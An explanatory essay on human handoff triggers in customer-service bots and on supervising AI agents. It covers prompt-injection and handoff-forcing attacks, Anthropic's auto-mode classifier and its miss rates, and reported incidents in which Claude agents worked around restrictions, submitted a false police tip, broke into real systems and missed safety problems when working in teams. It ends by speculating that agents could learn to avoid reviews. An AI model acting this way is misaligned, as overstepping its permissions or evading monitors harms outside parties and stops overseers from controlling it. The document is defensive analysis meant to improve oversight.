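None of the usual triggers was likely to stop these attacks, because the attacker could make a routine request, stay polite and get what they wanted without any visible failure. A topic trigger that sent every account recovery to a person might have helped, but only if that person made the check the software missed. The company could also have looked for the attack afterwards by checking a random sample of completed resets for email addresses that were new to the account.

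Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. It also put the affected accounts through a new security check. This was the right response to the theft, but shutting down a recovery tool also takes help away from people who are genuinely locked out. In an earlier letter, quoted in *41 state attorneys general tell Meta to do better*, state officials complained that the number of account takeover victims turning to them was straining their offices. They refused "to operate as the customer service representatives of your company".

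### Attacks that reach the worker through the chat

An attacker can also use a forced handoff to target the worker's computer. In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found they could make Lenovo's support bot, Lena, put malicious code into a chat. If the bot transferred the chat to a worker, the code could run in the worker's browser and steal the data that kept them logged in, as BetaNews explains in *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions*. An attacker could then have posed as the worker. The researchers told Lenovo before they published, and it is unclear whether criminals had used the flaw, according to CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo's "People-Pleasing" AI Chatbot*.

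This attack worked as soon as the worker opened the conversation, even if they believed nothing the customer wrote. The defence is to treat whatever the bot writes as untrusted and display it as plain text, which does not inconvenience honest customers.

Attackers may also target the software a support bot is built on. Google has patched a flaw in a platform that many companies use to build these bots. An intruder who controlled one bot could have read its conversations and impersonated it, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Such an intruder could presumably also promise a handoff that never happened.

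### Airbnb's red team and its secret thresholds

Before launching its new assistant widely, Airbnb had testers attack it (red-teaming). Zhao and colleagues report that the testers then tried to reproduce 24 of the problems they had found in the new assistant on the old one. Six people made 123 attempts and reproduced each problem at least once. Airbnb also ran automated attacks based on templates. After several rounds of fixes, the new assistant did at least as well as the old one on all three main templates.

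This is fair evidence that the redesign did not create new kinds of weakness, but the assistant already serving customers also had all 24 problems. The testers looked for problems in the new system and then tried them on the old one, so the result cannot show which system has fewer problems. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the problems involved forcing or preventing a handoff. The template results may also overstate how well the new assistant performs, because the developers had been fixing its failures on those same templates.

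Airbnb sends suspected manipulators to human staff, which is kinder to wrongly flagged customers than blocking them. But it also lets anyone reach staff by writing something that looks like an attack, and it gives real attackers a second chance with a worker. Airbnb could limit this risk by telling the worker why the conversation was transferred.

Airbnb keeps its detector settings secret, which makes it harder to write a message that falls just short of the handoff threshold. This protection is limited because an attacker who can send many messages and see which ones lead to a handoff can learn roughly where the threshold is. Airbnb could let outsiders judge the detectors without revealing the thresholds by publishing how many warranted handoffs the detectors miss, or by letting an independent auditor test them.

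Keeping handoff triggers secret harms honest users less at Airbnb than it would elsewhere, because they can ask for a person at any point without knowing the other triggers. If a company kept its triggers secret and also ignored plain requests, its customers would have to guess how to reach a person.

### Defences and their effects on honest users

A company can hand angry customers to human staff without moving them ahead of polite ones in the queue. Customers then can't shorten their wait by getting angry, though they can still escape the bot. This also limits how much the trigger delays other customers, which matters because Wang and colleagues found that anger-triggered handoffs on Taobao led to much longer chats.

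The rule should ignore a customer's tone but still give priority to people in danger. Crisis Text Line cut the wait for its high-risk texters by sorting its queue. For ordinary problems, the company could count the wait from the customer's first message to the bot. Someone who had spent ten minutes with a failing bot would then be ahead of someone who had just arrived, whether or not they complained. People could still stall with the bot to get a better place, but they would spend as much time stalling as they saved in the queue.

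**Identity checks that carry over.** If the bot has already checked a customer's identity, the worker should see the result in the company's own records. An honest customer then doesn't have to repeat the check, and a thief who failed it can't try again with a more sympathetic worker. The result must not come from the chat or the bot's summary of it, because a customer can type a claim to have passed. The same applies when one worker passes a customer to another. In what Dada and colleagues call a warm transfer, the first worker can explain what they checked, but after a cold transfer the second worker has only the records.

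A weak identity check does more damage when everyone later relies on it, so a worker should check again before changing a password or sending a large refund. Stricter checks also turn away real owners. Suppose 1,000 people ask to recover an account and 20 of them are thieves. A check that rejects 95 percent of thieves and 5 percent of owners turns away 19 thieves and 49 owners, so almost three-quarters of the people it rejects are honest. Those owners need a way to reach a worker who can examine other evidence, even if that takes longer.

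A cap on repeated handoffs would slow down someone trying to flood the staff, but it would also block customers whose problems remain unsolved. The Taobao figures show that repeat contact is far too common to treat as abuse. A cap could also conflict with California's new requirement to give customers a way to ask for a person.

It would be safer to limit behaviour that honest customers rarely show, such as opening dozens of chats at once from one account. The system could send a customer who keeps returning with the same problem back to the same worker, or to someone with more authority. The customer could still talk to a person, but couldn't try one worker after another until somebody gave in.

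**Permissions that do not depend on the conversation** are the strongest of the four defences. The software sets the available actions based on the account, the order and the customer's verified identity, and no message can add to them. Airbnb's check on action cards works partly this way. Meta has promised to fix its ownership check before it brings back the recovery tool.

The same limits have to apply to staff. If a worker can make a change that the bot cannot, an attacker has a reason to force a handoff and try persuasion. But a worker with no more power than the bot can do little for an account owner who has lost both their phone and their old email address. One compromise is to let a worker approve an exception that takes effect a day later, after the company has sent a warning to every contact address it already has on file. This makes a legitimate owner wait a day, but it also gives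 the owner a chance to stop a request made by a thief.

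## What handoff evidence implies for supervising more capable AI agents

Fixed permissions limit the damage a support bot can do before a person steps in. AI agents use tools to carry out tasks, for example by running code, filling in forms or sending messages. Many have much wider permissions than a support bot, and an agent may take hundreds of actions that nobody checks. The closest equivalent to a handoff is a stop, where the agent pauses to ask a question, or a person or other software halts it. A person then supplies information, approves the next action or takes over the work.

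### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on ordinary use of AI agents, mostly Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Half of Claude Code's working turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20 percent of the time, and people with around 750 sessions more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

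Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but counting interruptions misses part of how new users supervise, because they can refuse an action when the agent asks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also set harder tasks than people who soon give up, and an interruption rate does not measure whether users stopped the actions that mattered.

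Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Common reasons Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
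| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32 percent of interruptions). Some of these interruptions were probably missed handoffs, because the agent could have asked first. Anthropic did not count them that way, and it acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The results therefore suggest that the agent can recognize hard tasks to some extent, but they do not measure the precision or recall of its questions. Another limitation is that Claude itself sorted the sessions by complexity and the stops by reason.

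### Asking while the answer is still useful

Benchmarks can more directly measure how agents use questions by removing information that a task requires. *LHAW* (2026) does this with long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking a simulated user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that LHAW has 285 such tasks and that models differed widely in how they used questions.

The instructions in *LHAW* warn the agent that critical information may be missing and tell it to use the tool for any missing details, though the agent still decides whether to ask. Real users who forget a detail give no such warning, so agents may ask less readily in ordinary work than in this test.

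*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* also points out that earlier methods for deciding when to ask set a confidence threshold but assume that an answer is equally useful at any point in the task. In the running example, an answer is more useful when more actions remain. Suppose an agent has 20 actions left, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and each wrong action does 24 units of harm. Asking one question takes up user time equivalent to 6 units of harm and raises the chance to 99 percent for every later action. Asking at the start prevents 20 × 0.04 × 24 = 19.2 units of harm on average. With only five actions left, the same question prevents 4.8 units, which is less than the 6 units of user time it takes.

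An agent that applied the basic rule to each action would never ask, because 95 percent is above the 75 percent threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe every action an agent takes as an implicit decision not to hand over. Their rule fits a single prediction well, but in a long task one answer can improve many later actions. An agent should therefore judge a question by its effect on the rest of the task, and this approach usually favours asking before work begins.

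### When users approve almost everything

Requiring an agent to ask for permission before every action may be less safe than it appears. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of these requests, and it warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests.

Fatigue is a reasonable worry when nearly every decision is the same, but the 93 percent figure alone does not prove it. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will also accept 93. To measure attention, a company could mix in a few test requests that users ought to refuse, whose actions are disabled, and see how many they accept late in a long session.

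Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a separate model to check riskier actions before they run. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. Most other actions go through a fast filter, and a slower stage uses reasoning to check any that the filter flags as possibly dangerous. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

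| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Because the sample included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, cites a later figure of 11 percent, though it may come from different cases.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are overeager. Both stages together would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. The fast filter alone would stop about nine, along with 850 harmless ones. If a person had to review every flag, catching that one extra action would bring back much of the fatigue. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the action could do.

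In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A low-confidence trigger cannot catch this kind of error, because an agent can assign a 99 percent probability to a deletion working and still not have permission to do it. Support bots face this problem less often, since a customer who asks for a refund plainly wants one.

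When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This repeated-failure trigger can cause unnecessary handoffs and can also miss overeager actions. The classifier blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, so an agent that takes 5,000 of them will average 20 false blocks, and a very long task may reach a person when nothing is wrong. If each overeager attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43 percent of the time. Real attempts are probably less independent, because the classifier may misread the same permission each time. Counting blocks is a useful backstop, but even a single irreversible action needs its own rule.

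Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. It sells agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions. But people could meet such a requirement by clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day without supervising much.

### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

The most direct evidence that agents fail to stop comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It groups the actions of Claude models on real websites and servers into four categories:

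- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages.

Most of these cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model could not complete the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year.

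Handoff triggers based on repeated failure can miss problems when an agent is persistent. When a support bot cannot find an order, there is usually some sign of it, such as the customer asking again. But an agent that gets around a paywall to reach data may finish the task and report success, with no visible failure, as in AT&T's wrong-task calls. A company therefore has to count the restrictions an agent runs into as well as the tasks it fails to complete.

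On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later. They found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

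A trigger based on anger or a request for a person could not have stopped this, because no user was taking part in the exchange. A trigger based on task failure would also have missed it, because the form went through. A list of sensitive sites might have caught it, and software that let the agent fill in forms but not submit them would have. Blocking submission is more reliable because nobody has to think of every sensitive site in advance.

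Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that a transcript review that began in July uncovered most of the cases. Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its agents work around restrictions. It has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably. The tools blocked every case in the report, but that is weak evidence that they would block new ones.

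Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a much more dangerous setting, a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had allowed internet access and removed the safeguards that come with general-release models, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary work. It does show that an agent with a difficult goal and open access can overstep often enough for testers to measure it.

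### Problems that nobody in the team takes on

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which can hand problems to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams deal with safety problems as well as a single agent does. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

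Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed sepsis case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. An agent that stayed within budget could catch at most half the cases, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

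The researchers gave the task to either a single agent or a team in which one agent managed eight coders. The table shows how much smaller a share of sepsis cases the software caught when a team wrote it.

| Model | Shortfall of the team |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point |

For Mythos Preview, the gap is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. On another of the researchers' tasks, it had the smallest gap of the five models. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of its individual agents, or from the team's behaviour on a different task.

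Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams less often tested whether the whole system was safe. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job.

Requiring every coder to report safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. One likely reason is that a coder who tests only one part of the software may never see the harm. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the system's safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

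These results support an earlier finding by some of the same researchers. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams met business goals better but were less aligned. The two studies share some tasks and researchers, so they are not fully independent.

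Neither result measures how often agents failed to hand off to people. The sepsis teams were compared with a single agent's choice, and that agent also settled a conflict between lives and money that a hospital would want a person to decide. The most useful lesson for companies is that a rule for passing on problems needs someone whose job is to look for them.

Passing work between agents can also make it unclear who authorised it. In Anthropic's auto mode, when one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instruction appears where a user's message would normally be, so the second agent's actions look fully authorised. The software therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. Support staff face a similar risk when they rely on a bot's summary to learn whether a customer has passed an identity check.

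### Which customer-service findings carry over

A model's own confidence is an unreliable handoff trigger, and this is the finding that carries over best to more capable agents. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in two-thirds of their combinations of model and case type, and recent incidents show what it can lead to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

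SecurityWeek reports that in one of these incidents, 87 percent of the model's recorded reasoning treated its targets as part of the exercise, and only 1 percent raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. The model never expressed doubt about its authorisation, and the session ended only when its computing budget ran out. A handoff trigger based on low confidence would have had almost nothing to detect. Shaikh identified this kind of confident error as the most damaging.

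An agent may not stop even when it has doubts. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. A company that wants doubt to lead to a handoff has to test whether it does, because better calibration alone may not change the agent's behaviour.

Late takeovers may be harder to repair, but this is less certain. On Taobao, handoffs made after customers became angry went worst, but Alibaba had not randomised their timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* examines when clarification helps an agent during a long task, but answering an agent's question is different from taking over after it has gone wrong. In one incident, an agent did stop too late. According to The Decoder, only one of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure recognised without prompting that it had reached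 an unrelated system and stopped. By then it had scanned about 9,000 real targets and compromised a company's application.

The reasons for acting early also differ. A support worker who arrives late has to win back an annoyed customer, whereas an agent's supervisor has to work out what the agent did and undo it. Undoing can be easy in programming because the software keeps earlier versions of each file, which is why auto mode lets agents edit project files without a check. An email to a customer is much harder to take back. This suggests that supervisors should step in before actions with outside effects but can often wait when the work is easy to reverse.

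Limited human attention is a greater problem in supervising agents than in supervising support bots. After finding the fourth hacking incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 75 working years. Automated review is unavoidable at this scale, but it also has errors. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

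The larger scan found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to establish what share of such incidents the scan catches. A scan that caught only half would still find all four about one time in 16.

Both kinds of system also benefit from triggers outside the model that does the work. Airbnb made handoff a separate tool, logs its use, and lets fixed code override the main model on safety topics. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's tests for attempts to escape the testing environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

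The auto mode classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. More context is not always harmful, since it helped GPT-4o recognise frustrated callers. But designers should be cautious about letting a trigger judge an agent using evidence the agent wrote.

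### Where the comparison breaks down

Two of the five triggers depend on someone talking to the bot. A customer can ask for a person or get angry, and one who does neither may still repeat a question. When an agent works overnight, there may be no one to give these signals. If auto mode reaches its limit of blocked actions when no user is connected, it ends the process. That prevents further harm but leaves the task unfinished, which could cause new problems if the agent was halfway through moving a company's records.

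An agent may affect people who are not its users. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had filled in their form, so they could not have asked for a person. A law like California's AB 1609 would not help them, because it protects only a business's own customers. A website owner would need a way to identify the agent's operator and report a problem.

Irreversible actions are rare but hard to handle with a threshold. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions taken by agents running on its models through other companies' software were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action were equally likely to be irreversible, 55 percent of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. In practice, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Claude also classified each action without seeing the whole task.

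In the running example, a wrong answer costs 24 and the threshold is 75 percent. If an irreversible mistake costs 2,400, the threshold rises to 99.75 percent. A company would need about 1,200 comparable actions without an error before it could be reasonably sure that the agent was that reliable. For most irreversible actions, no such record will exist, so a fixed rule that the agent must stop before acting, like a sensitive-topic list, makes more sense than a confidence score.

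The person may also understand the task less well than the agent. If a reviewer makes the right choice 60 percent of the time, the expected loss from handing over is 6 + 0.40 × 24 = 15.6, and the threshold falls to 35 percent. This calculation implies that agents should consult people less as they become more capable, which may be right when the question is whether a piece of code will work. It is wrong when the question is what the user wants or has permitted, because the user is the authority on that, however little they know about code. A request for approval should therefore explain the consequences in terms the user can judge, for instance that the agent is about to delete files that four colleagues use.

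People already supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. It regards such figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step is impractical. Reviewers are also most likely to overlook mistakes on these tasks.

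Finally, an agent might learn to avoid triggering a review. If developers reward it for completed tasks and a review slows it down, training could favour actions that don't set off the trigger. Customers also learn to exploit handoff rules, but a training process can try far more variations than a customer can. This is an inference, and none of the incidents described here demonstrates it. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four hacking incidents, and the October workarounds look like efforts to finish a task.

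If an agent learned to avoid triggering reviews, the number of reviews would fall, just as it would if the agent had become safer. A company could tell the two apart only by checking a random sample of the work that triggered no review. The people or software doing the checking should look at what the agent changed and not rely on the agent's own account of the task.
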